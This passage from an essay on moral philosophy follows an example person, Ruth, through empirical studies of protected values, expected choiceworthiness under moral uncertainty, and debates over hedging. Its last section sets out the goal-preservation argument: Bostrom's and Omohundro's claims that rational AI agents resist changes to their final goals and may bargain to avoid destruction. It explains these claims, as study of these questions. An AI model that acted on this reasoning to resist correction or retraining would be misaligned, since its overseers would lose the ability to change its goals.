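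Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine that they had spent their lives connected to the experience machine by mistake and could now leave. Anyone who cared about reality for its own sake had a reason to leave. Nearly half chose to stay when he said nothing about their real lives, and about half did when he said they were really rich artists living in Monaco. When the alternative was a high-security prison, 87% stayed.

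The prison result proves little, since someone can value reality and still be unwilling to go to prison for it. The Monaco result is more interesting because it suggests that people who refuse to enter the machine are partly expressing a preference for the life they already have. However, people who choose to stay connected may do so to keep the friends they believe they have, rather than for pleasure. The groups were small and consisted of students, so the exact percentages don't matter much.

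Ruth can use the same trick on herself. In her tiny universe, she compared telling her friend the truth about his mother with lying to him. Suppose instead that a nurse has already told him his mother died peacefully, and he believes it. If Ruth would leave him with that belief, she may care less about whether he knows the truth than she had thought. She may instead object to telling lies herself, or prefer to leave things as they are.

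### Values that people call absolute

Some people say they would never trade a certain value for anything else. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called these "protected values" in *Protected Values* (1997). A person has a protected value for old forests if she thinks no benefit could justify cutting one down. Baron and Spranca suggested that such values are rules about actions rather than consequences. Someone with a protected value for forests may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if refusing wouldn't save any trees.

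A value can be terminal and settled without being protected. Ruth's honesty may be like this, since she would still lie to a murderer. Conversely, someone who now thinks that no benefit could justify a lie may be open to an argument that she is wrong. So people who stop saying "never" may only have discovered that something else matters more to them in an extreme case.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, examined how easily people give up protected values, meaning values they say they would not violate whatever the benefits. Leshner interviewed 50 students, some of whom she knew, about 13 actions, such as buying clothes made by young children or building a dam that threatened fish with extinction. On average, the students called 57% of the actions unacceptable whatever the benefits. Leshner then asked them to think of a benefit that would make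 each of these actions acceptable. They could do so about half the time, but they changed only about 10% of their absolute answers.

A drop of this kind could be noise. If people's answers vary at random and an experimenter asks again only about the absolute ones, some will be less absolute the second time even if she says nothing in between. A later online experiment with 63 people controlled for this by asking some of them for counterexamples to only half of the items. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items, and went from 46% to 47% on the rest. Thinking of counterexamples therefore changed people's answers, but only on the subjects they had thought about.

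People in the same experiment often kept an absolute answer even after writing down a benefit that would justify what they had called unacceptable. They withdrew the answer in 17 cases and kept it in 16. Those who kept it may not have taken their own counterexample seriously, or they may have seen the contradiction and not minded. Most of the counterexamples involved trading like for like, such as losing one species to save several, and someone who accepts such a trade can still refuse to sell a species for money.

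Baron and Leshner also asked people what they would do if two protected values conflicted. Each of the 32 people in this comparison imagined being president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights laws. Most of the time they either chose one or cut a little from both, much as they did with values they hadn't called absolute. In 23% of the conflicts between protected values, compared with 12% for the other values, they said that choices like this can always be avoided. People may find it easier to call a value absolute if they assume it will never conflict with another one.

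In the last experiment, people with protected values accepted a harm more than half the time when it had a one-in-ten-million chance of happening and would happen at most once. If they considered those values infinitely important, it is hard to see why they would accept even a small risk, since a government that takes enough small risks will eventually do the harm. But they may simply have treated one in ten million as zero. People with protected values also accepted harmful actions 36% of the time when they rated the actions before saying which values were absolute, but only 18% of the time when they rated them afterwards. Perhaps people who have just called a value absolute feel that they should stick to that answer.

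Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". Their samples were small and mostly young, so the description may not fit everyone, and other findings complicate it. A later paper, also called *Protected Values*, reports that people with strong protected values gave the same answers however the researchers described the options, while the answers of people with few such values depended heavily on the description. People with protected values also seem to care less about quantity, such as whether a large forest or a small one is destroyed. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, one way of asking confirmed this, but another showed that these people cared more about quantity than everyone else did. Because results can depend this much on how the questions are asked, it is risky to judge how firmly someone holds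 a value from one set of questions.

### Refusing to think about it

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react when someone else considers trading a sacred value for money, which Tetlock called a taboo trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), they described a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a transplant to save a small boy or on other things the hospital needed. People disapproved of the administrator if he let the boy die. They also thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys who would both die without a transplant, they thought better of him for taking his time.

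This makes it harder to interpret a refusal to inquire. If Ruth won't discuss what it would take for her to betray her friend, her commitment may be settled. But she may also have noticed that people distrust anyone who would discuss it, and if so, she might be willing to think about the question alone. Tetlock's participants were judging someone else, so his results are better evidence of the pressure on Ruth to look certain than of whether she is certain.

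### Opposition to genetically modified food

In a survey of American adults published in 2016, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found that 64% opposed genetically modified food. Of those opponents, 71% said it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks. The researchers called this group moral absolutists. Its members tended to feel disgust when they imagined eating such food, and the researchers concluded that better evidence about safety was unlikely to persuade them. If they were right, nearly half of American adults had a basic judgment, in Sen's sense, about a fairly new technology.

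Edward Royzman and his colleagues disagreed. They argued that most opponents are worried about harm and that the survey question doesn't rule this out. Someone convinced that modified food is dangerous may struggle to imagine that the risks are small and may answer as if they were large. She might also use the word "prohibited" to express how strongly she feels. Royzman and his colleagues also argued that fear explains this opposition better than disgust does, and someone who fears something may change her mind if she learns it is safe.

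One of Baron and Leshner's experiments provides some evidence about how firmly people hold moral commitments. They asked 49 people to imagine that they were government officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Its possible benefits were as large as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and its possible harms ranged from giving a few people stomach aches to driving several species to extinction. After each case, people chose from a list of statements. In 19% of cases they said that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, but in just 4% did they say that it was unacceptable even then.

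Even the people who gave one of these two answers sometimes approved the wheat. They approved it 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, but only about 8% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten. These people responded to risk, as Royzman would expect. However, the questionnaire repeatedly mentioned possible harms, and anyone who thought it wrong to alter nature at all may have found little in it that expressed their view. The sample was also small and made up of online volunteers. The experiment makes it doubtful that half of Americans would reject a harmless crop, but it can't rule out that some would.

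A shopper who refuses genetically modified food whatever the evidence may also be following a fixed rule because she doesn't trust the companies that produce the evidence. In that case she follows the rule because she values her health, but the survey question would count her as an absolutist.

### How people respond to arguments

The experiments so far mostly concern what people would give up for a benefit. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tried to change people's belief in a moral principle by giving them a case that conflicted with it, as philosophers do. (This is the psychologist Zachary Horne, not the Horne who wrote about Greenie.) The principle was that when lives are at stake, people should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as they can. Most people agree with it, but most also think that a surgeon must not kill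 one healthy person and use his organs to save five patients.

In the first experiment, people judged a series of stories that ended with either the surgeon story or one unrelated to morality, then rated their agreement with the principle. Those who had read about the surgeon agreed with it less, by about 0.8 standard deviations. About six hours later, the difference was still about 0.6. A second experiment gave similar results. It also included people who rated the principle only after the delay, and among them, those who had read about the surgeon again agreed with it less. The researchers had hidden the principle among other statements, so people probably did not lower their ratings just to look consistent.

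Only 67 of the 195 people who started the first experiment came back for its second part, and only 120 of the 373 who started the second experiment did. Horne and colleagues found no reliable difference between the first ratings of those who returned and those who dropped out. A more basic limit is that nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the researchers inferred from a difference between two groups that people had changed their minds.

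Horne and colleagues also mention that some people may not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing. Someone who agreed with the principle while imagining a doctor working through the night would agree with it less after reading about the surgeon, but only because she had noticed what it said, without changing any moral view. Even if people did revise a belief, they may have kept all their ends. They may have valued both saving lives and not killing innocent people from the start, and realised that the principle left out the second. Ruth did something similar when she changed her principle about lying to allow surprise parties.

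Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, gave people much longer to think. They surveyed 137 students at the beginning and end of a moral philosophy course at Princeton, along with 62 students who did not take it. The students rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable they found practices such as eating meat and abortion. They also said how confident they were and how much each judgment relied on intuition and on deliberation.

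The researchers measured how far each answer moved in either direction. Random changes don't cancel out on that measure and look like changes of mind, so the researchers needed a second group for comparison. The philosophy students' answers moved about a quarter of a point further than the other group's, and the philosophy students were more likely to switch sides. The course never got to seatbelt laws or vaccine mandates, and the students' views on those two issues didn't change, which makes it more likely that the readings and discussions caused the other changes.

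By the end of the course, the philosophy students said they relied more on deliberation and less on intuition. Students who relied less on intuition than before were more likely to have changed their views. Those who relied more on deliberation had become more confident, but they were no more likely to have changed their minds. If this holds for other people, Ruth could think about honesty for a year and only become surer of what she already believed. When she applies the inquiry test to herself, she should consider whether she ever doubts her first reactions, as well as how much she has read.

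However, the students had chosen whether to take the course, and the findings rely on students' reports of their own thinking. Someone who has changed her mind about eating meat may call her old view just an intuition because she no longer agrees with it. The researchers also had too few students to test the link with intuition for each issue separately, so they couldn't tell which issues accounted for it.

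People also respond to things that are not arguments. In six studies with 2,671 participants, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told people that a behaviour was common (80% of others did it) or uncommon (20% did), and people adjusted their beliefs about what one ought to do. This may be reasonable for a convention such as which fork to use, since what is common largely settles what is right. It is less clear why a harmful act should be more acceptable because it is popular. Someone might treat other people's conduct as a sign of what they believe and give their opinion some weight, or she might just want to fit in. She would give the same answer on a questionnaire either way, but only in the first case would she be treating her moral view as something that evidence could correct.

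### Whether moral views last

A view that changes back the next day probably never changed much, but few of these experiments waited more than six hours to check. A 2025 news item from Hobart and William Smith Colleges describes studies in which the psychologist Stephanie Anglin and her students gave people strong evidence about capital punishment, gun control or video games. Older research had found that people often treat evidence against their view of the death penalty as support for it, and Anglin also expected people to resist. But many changed their beliefs, and in many cases the change was still there the next day.

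Those changes may have little to do with people's terminal values. Someone who learns that executions don't deter murderers can stop believing in deterrence but still want murderers to die. Someone else may turn against the death penalty because she supported it only to save lives. To tell them apart, we would have to ask both whether they would bring the death penalty back if the evidence changed again.

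In *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, Dias (2025) found no convincing evidence that stable opinions on policy are substantially more principled than unstable ones. Political scientists have often assumed that an opinion held for years is more likely to rest on a deep value than one that changes every few months. Dias tested this assumption with two large surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly, more than 22,000 in all. He mentions recent research suggesting that party loyalty may do more than values to keep opinions stable.

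His working paper is about government policies, not about whether to lie to a friend, and a view on policy can change because the facts do. A person might value equality all her life and still change her mind about taxes several times. But people can also keep a moral view for a long time because their friends share it, or because nothing has ever made them think about it. Ruth's thirty years of honesty are therefore not enough reason to think that she values honesty for its own sake.

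## How the distinction changes decisions under moral uncertainty

Ruth may never learn whether her commitment to honesty is a provisional belief or a terminal value, and her friend is still waiting for an answer. The distinction may not affect what she tells him, because someone who doubts whether honesty matters in itself and someone who is sure that it matters a little can have good reason to say the same thing. But only the first has anything to gain by finding out more about what matters, so the two should act differently before they answer.

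### Scoring the lie on two moral views

The choiceworthiness of an option on a moral view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is right. Someone who is unsure between several views can work out an option's expected choiceworthiness by multiplying its score on each view by her credence in the view and adding up the results:

EC(option) = Σ P(view) × C(option, view)

This is the expected utility formula from Yudkowsky's penicillin example, with moral views in place of outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness and using other rules only when the sum is not well defined.

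Suppose Ruth knows every relevant fact about her friend and the lie's effects. She has a credence of 0.6 that only welfare matters and 0.4 that honesty also matters in itself (these numbers are invented). If only welfare matters, the lie is better because it comforts him. If honesty matters too, the wrong of deceiving him cancels out the comfort, and telling the truth has a little value because it is honest.

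| | Only welfare matters (0.6) | Honesty also matters (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lie** | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| **Truth** | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |

Ruth should tell the truth, even though she thinks the lie is probably the better choice. She loses 4 points by telling the truth if only welfare matters, but 8 by lying if honesty matters too. Lying therefore has the larger expected loss, even though that loss is less likely to occur. She should lie only if her credence that only welfare matters rises above two-thirds.

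### What the answer would be worth

Now suppose Ruth can find out for certain which view is right before she speaks. If she learns that only welfare matters, she will tell the lie, which scores 10. If she learns that honesty matters too, she will tell the truth, which scores 8. Her expected score before she finds out is therefore 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. She can expect 6.8 if she answers now, so the value of this moral information to her is 2.4. If she could settle the question overnight, and making her friend wait until tomorrow lowered the score by 1 point on either view, she ought to make him wait.

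Real sources of moral information are worth less than this because they can be wrong. Suppose Ruth consults someone who gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever view is right, and she updates her credences accordingly. Either answer moves her credence far enough that she will follow it. Her expected score is then 0.6 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6) + 0.4 × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0), or 8.08, so his advice is worth 1.28. A book that could only move her credence in the welfare view to 0.55 or 0.65 would be worth nothing for this decision, since she would tell the truth either way.

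Ruth's cousin Clare values a fixed blend of the same two scales for its own sake, with 60% of the weight on the first and 40% on the second, and no argument would change this. In effect she is certain that honesty matters, but gives it only two-fifths of the importance it has on Ruth's second view. Clare scores the lie at 6.0 and the truth at 6.8, so she makes the same choice as Ruth. But if a reliable adviser offered to tell her whether honesty matters in itself, she would give up nothing to hear the answer, because her scores would stay the same. Making her friend wait until tomorrow would leave him a point worse off, with no benefit.

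Someone who values only welfare, and has no doubts about it, would tell the lie because it scores 10 and the alternative scores 6. He would also have no reason to consult the adviser.

Honesty may be a terminal value for both Ruth and Clare, since on Ruth's second view it matters in itself. They act differently because Ruth's view is provisional. Someone deciding whether to spend another month thinking about her values therefore needs the last three of the earlier tests, which concern her openness to changing her mind, more than the tests of whether she values something for its own sake.

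### Doubt that nothing could resolve

Suppose nobody could ever learn anything that bears on Ruth's question. Her credences would stay at 0.6 and 0.4, so she would always multiply the two scales by those numbers, as Clare does. The cousins would therefore agree about every choice, and neither would give up anything for moral information, because none would exist.

The result holds for any number of views. If the credences P₁, P₂, … can't change, then choosing the option with the highest value of P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … is the same as maximizing a single utility function with those credences as fixed weights. Someone who saw only a person's choices therefore could not tell whether she had doubt that nothing could resolve or a fixed blend of values.

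The two cousins may still think differently. Ruth thinks she may be wronging her friend whatever she does, and may feel she owes him an apology if it turns out that she has. Clare knows what she gave up and thinks it was worth it.

Few people's doubts are completely unresolvable, though. The Ruth who has read both sides for twenty years may expect her credence to stay where it is, but she probably allows some chance that she will come across a new argument. A one-in-a-hundred chance of learning the answer before she had to speak would be worth 0.024 points to her. She would act like Clare nearly all the time, but she would still consider a proof if someone offered her one.

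An anti-realist whose values are under-defined is closer to Clare. Once Ruth has learned that reflection would not settle whether she values honesty for its own sake, she has no answer left to find. She has to choose how much weight to give honesty, and after that her values are a fixed blend.

### Comparing scores across views

The calculation assumes that a point on one view is worth as much as a point on the other. Ruth could describe the honesty view equally well with scores of 0 and 0.8, just as we can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Telling the truth would still be better on that view, but its expected choiceworthiness would fall to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.92, and by this calculation Ruth should lie. Shrinking the honesty scale by only a quarter would produce a tie. If nothing makes one choice of units correct, the formula doesn't determine what she should do.

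Clare doesn't have this problem, because her values already include how much honesty she would give up for a given amount of comfort. Ruth, however, needs a further reason to think that 8 points on one view is twice as much as 4 points on the other.

Ted Lockhart proposed treating moral theories equally in each situation by giving the best option on every theory the same top score and the worst option the same bottom score. If those scores are 1 and 0, lying scores 1 on Ruth's more probable view and 0 on the other, and telling the truth scores the reverse. Lying now has the higher expected score, 0.6 to 0.4. Whenever two views rank two options in opposite ways, this rule follows the more probable view, so it ignores how much is at stake on each. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, objects that Lockhart imposes the comparison from outside instead of finding it in the theories,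 and that moral theories are not the kind of thing anyone can treat fairly.

Sepielli had suggested using what the two views have in common. Both of Ruth's views count her friend's comfort, so she might fix the units by assuming that a given amount of comfort is worth the same on each. Toby Ord and Brian Hedden pointed out that this method overlooks cases where two theories rank the same things in the same order and agree on the ratios between differences in value, but one treats every difference as larger. For Ruth, this would mean that if honesty matters, comfort also matters more, which seems odd. It is less odd when the theories have little in common, such as utilitarianism and the Ten Commandments. The example therefore works best for someone who is unsure whether to add one more item to the things she already values.

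### Subjectivists and their future selves

Some people think Ruth has no reason to hedge. *Why I Don't Account for Moral Uncertainty*, a forum post by a subjectivist, compares moral disagreement to disagreement about whether apples are tasty. If one person thinks bribery is wrong and another thinks it is acceptable, neither is mistaken, so neither should give any weight to the chance that the other is right. If Ruth were a subjectivist, she would ask what she cares about and act on it. She would lie if she cared only about welfare, and tell the truth if she had Clare's mix of values.

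The post considers two ways of bringing moral uncertainty back. The first is a wager. Let P be the probability that moral realism is true, and suppose that if it is false, nothing matters. The expected value of any action is then P × (its value if realism is true) + (1 − P) × 0, so we lose nothing by acting as if realism were true. The subjectivist replies that even if we accept the wager, we can't use it to decide what to do. He finds every possible moral truth equally strange, so he thinks each one is as likely as its opposite. For example, the chance that happiness is objectively good cancels out the chance that it is objectively bad.

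This reply is too quick. As one reader commented, many more people have thought that happiness is good than that it is bad, and even weak evidence breaks the tie. Another reader pointed out that the subjectivist could be wrong about subjectivism. But the wager is no better, because subjectivists have no reason to accept its premise that nothing matters without moral facts. Things already matter to them, as Ruth's friend does to Ruth.

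The second way, which the post credits to Ruairí Donnelly, does not depend on there being moral facts. A person who is unsure what she will value later may choose to give those future values some weight now. Suppose Ruth cares only about welfare today but thinks there is a 40% chance that she will value honesty for its own sake in ten years. If she weights each possible future self by its probability, she gets the same figures as before and tells the truth. Finding out which self she will become would also be worth up to 2.4 points to her. The post's author declines to give his own future values this weight. He expects them to be closer to the average person's, and he sees the choice as a matter of personal preference.

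Before giving her future values any weight, Ruth might reasonably want to know why they would change. She may come to value honesty because she has thought about it, or stop valuing it because she has taken a job in which everyone lies. Donnelly's proposal, as the post describes it, treats these changes the same way. A reader of the post asked about giving weight to one's idealised values instead, and Ruth could investigate those without believing in moral facts. Whether she should also guard against some changes in her values is a separate question.

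### Whether moral doubt should affect what anyone does

The case for considering moral doubts when we make decisions rests largely on an analogy with how we treat other doubts. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in twenty years, and a device that costs a million dollars could deflect it. Sepielli takes it as obvious that we should build the device, even though the money will almost certainly be wasted. He thinks a small chance of doing something gravely wrong can deserve the same consideration.

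Brian Weatherson accepts this for factual uncertainty but rejects it for moral uncertainty. In his examples, Carla is baking a cake and could use a powder that is probably sweetener but might be arsenic, and Martha is thinking of ordering a steak that is probably permissible to eat but might be seriously wrong to eat. Weatherson thinks Carla does wrong if she uses the powder, even if it turns out to be sweetener, but Martha does wrong only if eating meat really is wrong.

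Harman (2015) defends a similar view in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*. She imagines a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a conservative speaker who thinks teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, he now has a 10% credence that the speaker is right, though he has learned no new facts about women or driving. If the speaker thinks the wrong is grave enough, someone who weighs moral views by their stakes has to conclude that the father should break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach his daughter to drive, and that she would be right to resent him if he refused.

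Her main argument is about blame. We can apply it to a slaveholder who is certain that morality requires him to beat the people he has enslaved:

1. Suppose that what a person should do, given her state of mind, depends on her moral credences. Then someone who is certain of a false moral view does what she should, in this sense, when she acts on it.
2. People are to blame for an act only if, in this sense, they should not have done it. If Anne gives her husband what she has every reason to think is medicine, and it is poison, she is not to blame for poisoning him.
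3. So the slaveholder is not to blame for the beatings.
4. But he is to blame for them. So what a person should do does not depend on her moral credences.

Harman concludes that what a person should do usually depends on their beliefs about the facts and on which moral view is true. Ruth should tell the truth if honesty matters enough in itself and lie if only welfare matters, regardless of her credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

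Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, answers that the relevant probabilities are epistemic rather than measures of how confident someone feels. A forecaster who says that rain is 70% likely expresses her confidence, but she is talking about the rain, not her own mind, and she can be wrong however sure she feels. Sepielli thinks moral claims can have such probabilities too. If so, the slaveholder's certainty doesn't excuse him, because the view he is certain of was never probable. The father can likewise reply that the conservative speaker's view may deserve a probability far below 10%.

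This is a good reply to the slaveholder, but it makes Ruth's calculation harder. She now needs to know how probable the two views actually are, which she can't learn from her own credences. Sepielli admits that it is hard to say what fixes such a probability. We can call a coin toss 50% likely to land heads because nobody can see the future, but if people can discover moral truths just by thinking, no moral truth seems to be hidden from Ruth in that way. Hedden uses this as an objection in *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), arguing that ignorance of some ordinary facts can excuse people because nobody can know those facts, whereas moral facts can in principle be known. But a proof about even numbers and primes may also be within reach in principle, and a mathematician who has to bet on the answer today can still bet well or badly.

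In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) argues that views like Harman's and Weatherson's require something that people can't do. A doctor has three drugs. One of the first two will cure her patient and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. The third will leave him with a few minor symptoms. She should prescribe the third, although she knows it isn't the best. Telling her to prescribe the best drug would be useless, since she could obey only by luck.

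Tarsney thinks the same is true of moral doubt. Susan, who had one vial of a drug for a woman and a chimpanzee, knew that splitting it was not the best choice on either of her views, but she could only have guessed which choice was best. Ruth can't decide to follow whichever of her two views is true, either. Harman can still say what Ruth ought to have done and whether she was to blame, but Ruth wants advice she can use before she knows which view is true.

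People normally expect to choose better if they learn what matters, and Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, examines an argument for hedging that starts from this idea. But he also finds that the idea is inconsistent with the principle that learning ordinary facts is useful. This conflict doesn't affect Ruth's case here, because she already knows the facts, but it is a reason for care when someone is unsure of both the facts and what matters.

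### Keeping the two kinds of doubt apart

Harman and Weatherson need to separate doubts about facts from doubts about morality, but some critics argue that the two are too entangled to separate. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, discusses an example by Abelard Podgorski. An honest angel who knows exactly what is good gives Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She can tell from the noise inside that it holds either an azzip or a buzzip, two rare creatures. She is evenly divided between two moral theories. On the first, releasing an azzip has a value of +1 and releasing a buzzip has a value of −2, and on the second these values are reversed.

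Heloise should obviously open the box. But suppose the first theory is true, and we ignore her moral doubts and use only her even odds about the creature. The expected value of opening the box is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she should leave it shut. The calculation would be the same if a devil had given her the box and promised something very bad.

Robinson replies that the sum leaves out the most important fact, that an honest angel has promised something good. Heloise can rely on this promise without considering either theory, just as she would trust a pie from a friend without working out what the baker calls his fillings.

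In a harder case from MacAskill and Ord, Sophie is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she lacks a fact about what chickens experience or a moral view about what makes something a person. If only the first kind of doubt counts, she doesn't know whether hers does. Robinson thinks Harman's side can escape this problem too, but only by giving up the usual definition of the two kinds of uncertainty, which depends on whether the doubt is about a moral fact or an ordinary one. Many of Ruth's doubts are like Sophie's. She may not know whether she is unsure what deception does to a friendship or unsure how much that matters.

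### Caring about people or about doing right

A different objection concerns Ruth's motives. Michael Smith wrote that good people care directly about things like honesty, justice, and the happiness of their children and friends, and that someone who cares only about doing what is right makes a fetish of morality. Weatherson uses this idea against hedging. Martha doesn't value the interests of cows, so if she turns down the steak because eating it might be wrong, she must be acting out of concern for morality as such. The same objection seems to apply to Ruth if she tells her friend a painful truth only because lying might be wrong.

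Tarsney finds the charge unconvincing even where it applies. An airline pilot may check the de-icing fluid out of concern for her passengers without thinking of them at every step, and a person can likewise care about doing right without constantly thinking about rightness. Most of us also admire someone who returns a tax refund that was too large "because it was the right thing to do".

Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, denies that the charge fits at all. If Martha has some credence that the cow's suffering matters, then that suffering itself can move her, though less than it would if she were sure. If asked to explain, she may say "it might be wrong", but people speak carefully when they aren't certain, so her words may not describe her motive. Similarly, Ruth's credence of 0.4 may give her some direct concern that her friend should know the truth about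 his mother. Smith's own account of motivation allows for this, since he holds that the force of a moral judgment depends on both its importance and the person's confidence in it. Sepielli adds that a bad motive would not show that hedging was the wrong policy, since people can do what they should for bad reasons.

Weatherson also compares Martha to a man who passes an art gallery on his way home. The man gets nothing out of art but slightly suspects that appreciating beauty is part of a good life, whether or not one enjoys it. Weatherson thinks it would be strange for him to go in for that reason. Tarsney replies that this seems strange only because hardly anyone believes that staring joylessly at paintings is good for you. In his more plausible example, someone is unsure whether a good life consists of pleasant moments or of being satisfied when she looks back, and psychologists have found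 that people can have one without the other. It would be sensible for her to sometimes give up a little pleasure for something she will be glad to have done.

These replies explain how Ruth can choose well while she is in doubt, but not what would make her try to resolve the doubt. If she cared only about her friend's comfort and, to a lesser degree, his knowing the truth, she would have the same motives as Clare, who had no reason to consult the adviser. Aboodi (2016), in *One Thought Too Few*, argues that concern for doing right is necessary here, because a person who is justifiably unsure of her basic values, and for whom it is morally important to resolve the doubt, is badly placed to respond well without it.

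Ruth's concern need not be as cold as critics suggest. Tarsney discusses Jamie Dreier's suggestion that a good person wants to care, for its own sake, about whatever matters. If Ruth became convinced that honesty mattered, this desire would lead her to care about honesty directly, and her concern would no longer depend on any thought about morality. The desire would also give her a reason to find out whether honesty matters. Anyone who holds her terminal values provisionally must have something like this desire. A critic who thinks that good people lack it is in effect saying that they are all like Clare.

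### Weighing views by how much one would care

Expected choiceworthiness takes its scores from the moral views and ignores what the person herself wants. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, thinks this causes three of the approach's problems. Some moral views supply no scores. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid lying but don't specify how bad it is. Scores from different views may also not be comparable. Finally, a view that nobody finds likely can determine the choice if its scores are large enough.

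His example of a lottery winner illustrates the last problem. On an impartial view, giving the money to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving it to her family scores 10. On a view that favours relatives, the scores are 40 and 60. If her credence is 0.4 in the impartial view and 0.6 in the other, the expected score is 424 for the charity and 40 for her family. The charity would still score slightly higher if her credence in the impartial view were only 0.02.

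Makins proposes asking how much the person would want each option if she supposed that a given view was true:

ED(option) = Σ P(view) × D(option, supposing the view is true)

D measures desire, all things considered, so it includes the person's own interests and anything else she cares about. In one of his examples, which is close to Ruth's, someone is deciding whether to tell a friend the painful truth about the friend's terrible singing. He gives some credence to an absolute ban on dishonesty, which assigns no scores. He can still imagine that the ban is correct and ask how much he would then want to tell the truth.

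The other two problems also become easier. All the numbers now measure one person's desires, so they don't need to be converted between moral theories. The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that it makes no sense to compare desires across different suppositions. Makins answers with Bradley's own example, in which going to the beach is desirable if it is sunny and not if it is raining. Extreme views also stop dominating the decisions of anyone who would not care about them to an extreme degree. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.001 in a view on which any lie scores −1,000,000. The usual formula subtracts 1,000 points from the lie's score, which decides the matter. If she would want to avoid the lie only 50 points more even supposing the view was true, the formula subtracts 0.05. The problem returns for philosophers who think that moral judgments necessarily override every other motive,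 but Makins suggests that they should not mind.

The proposal can also represent a person whom the usual formula leaves out. Suppose Ruth has the same credences as before, but honesty is an end she would keep whatever the argument. Even supposing that only welfare matters, she wants to tell her friend the truth more than she wants to lie to him, perhaps by 12 to 10. Since she wants to tell the truth on either supposition, learning which view is right is worth nothing to her, whereas under the usual formula it would be worth 2.4. If her credence that only welfare matters rose to 0.9, the lie would score higher under the usual formula, by 9 to 6.2, but she would still tell the truth.

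MacAskill and colleagues could object that this Ruth has a defect, since on their account a good person's concerns follow her moral beliefs. Makins agrees that people may deserve moral criticism for what they want. But he is only describing how someone can choose sensibly given her desires and credences, and he thinks she can be consistent however much or little she cares about morality. His rule therefore can't distinguish Ruth, who would go on telling her friends the truth if she learned that honesty didn't matter, from a slaveholder who would go on keeping slaves if he learned that slavery was wrong.

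## When to let one's values change and when to guard them

Ruth has made all her calculations with her current values, but those may change. Suppose a firm offers her a sales job where everyone tells small lies. She expects that after five years there she will no longer care about honesty, because she will have got used to lying without learning anything about whether it is wrong. She could instead spend a year reading moral philosophy, which might also lead her to tell kind lies. Whether she should avoid either change depends partly on whether she treats honesty as an end or as her best estimate of what matters.

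### The argument for preserving one's ends

The best-known argument for guarding one's ends comes from writers on AI, who often tell it as a story about Gandhi. In the version in *Preference stability*, Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would then murder people and he now thinks this would be bad. It makes no difference to him that his later self would approve.

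The general argument has four steps:

1. An agent chooses actions by how well they serve the ends it has now.
2. In the future, it will act on whatever ends it has then.
3. If its ends change, its later actions will probably serve its present ends less well.
4. So it has a reason now to prevent the change.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) limits the argument for guarding one's values to final goals, Bostrom's term for terminal values, because any sensible agent will change its subgoals as it learns. The agent doesn't have to care about its own character or consistency to guard its final goals. Gandhi, for example, protects his pacifism for the sake of the people he would otherwise kill.

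In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an AI that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them. It would then work against everything it used to want, so he expects such systems to protect their goals carefully. Even a mild change can count as a loss. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot resists being changed to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

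An agent can also have reasons to accept new ends. Omohundro mentions an agent that comes to value revenge for its own sake and lets its enemies know, so that they believe its threats. A defeated military system might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones if it would otherwise be destroyed. Bostrom adds that an agent may have ends about its own ends, such as wanting to be moved by compassion. In each case the agent judges the change by its existing ends, which is the same reasoning that usually leads it to guard them.

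People seem much more relaxed about changes to their values than Gandhi. Bostrom suggests that we often let our values drift because we don't know precisely what they are, and that we want our beliefs about them to change as we learn about ourselves. But people also choose to change the values themselves. A woman who has never much liked children may decide to have one, knowing that she will come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom thinks she may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, in which case she is still acting on an end she has now.

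### Why the argument does not protect an estimate

The argument relies on judging a change in values by the agent's present ends. Ruth, who thinks lying is probably wrong in itself, wants to act on whichever moral view is right, so she would judge the change by that standard instead. If honesty turns out not to matter, she will do better by that standard once she has stopped caring about it, so the third step fails.

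Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe a case in which you are sure that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you think so. The belief may still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it.

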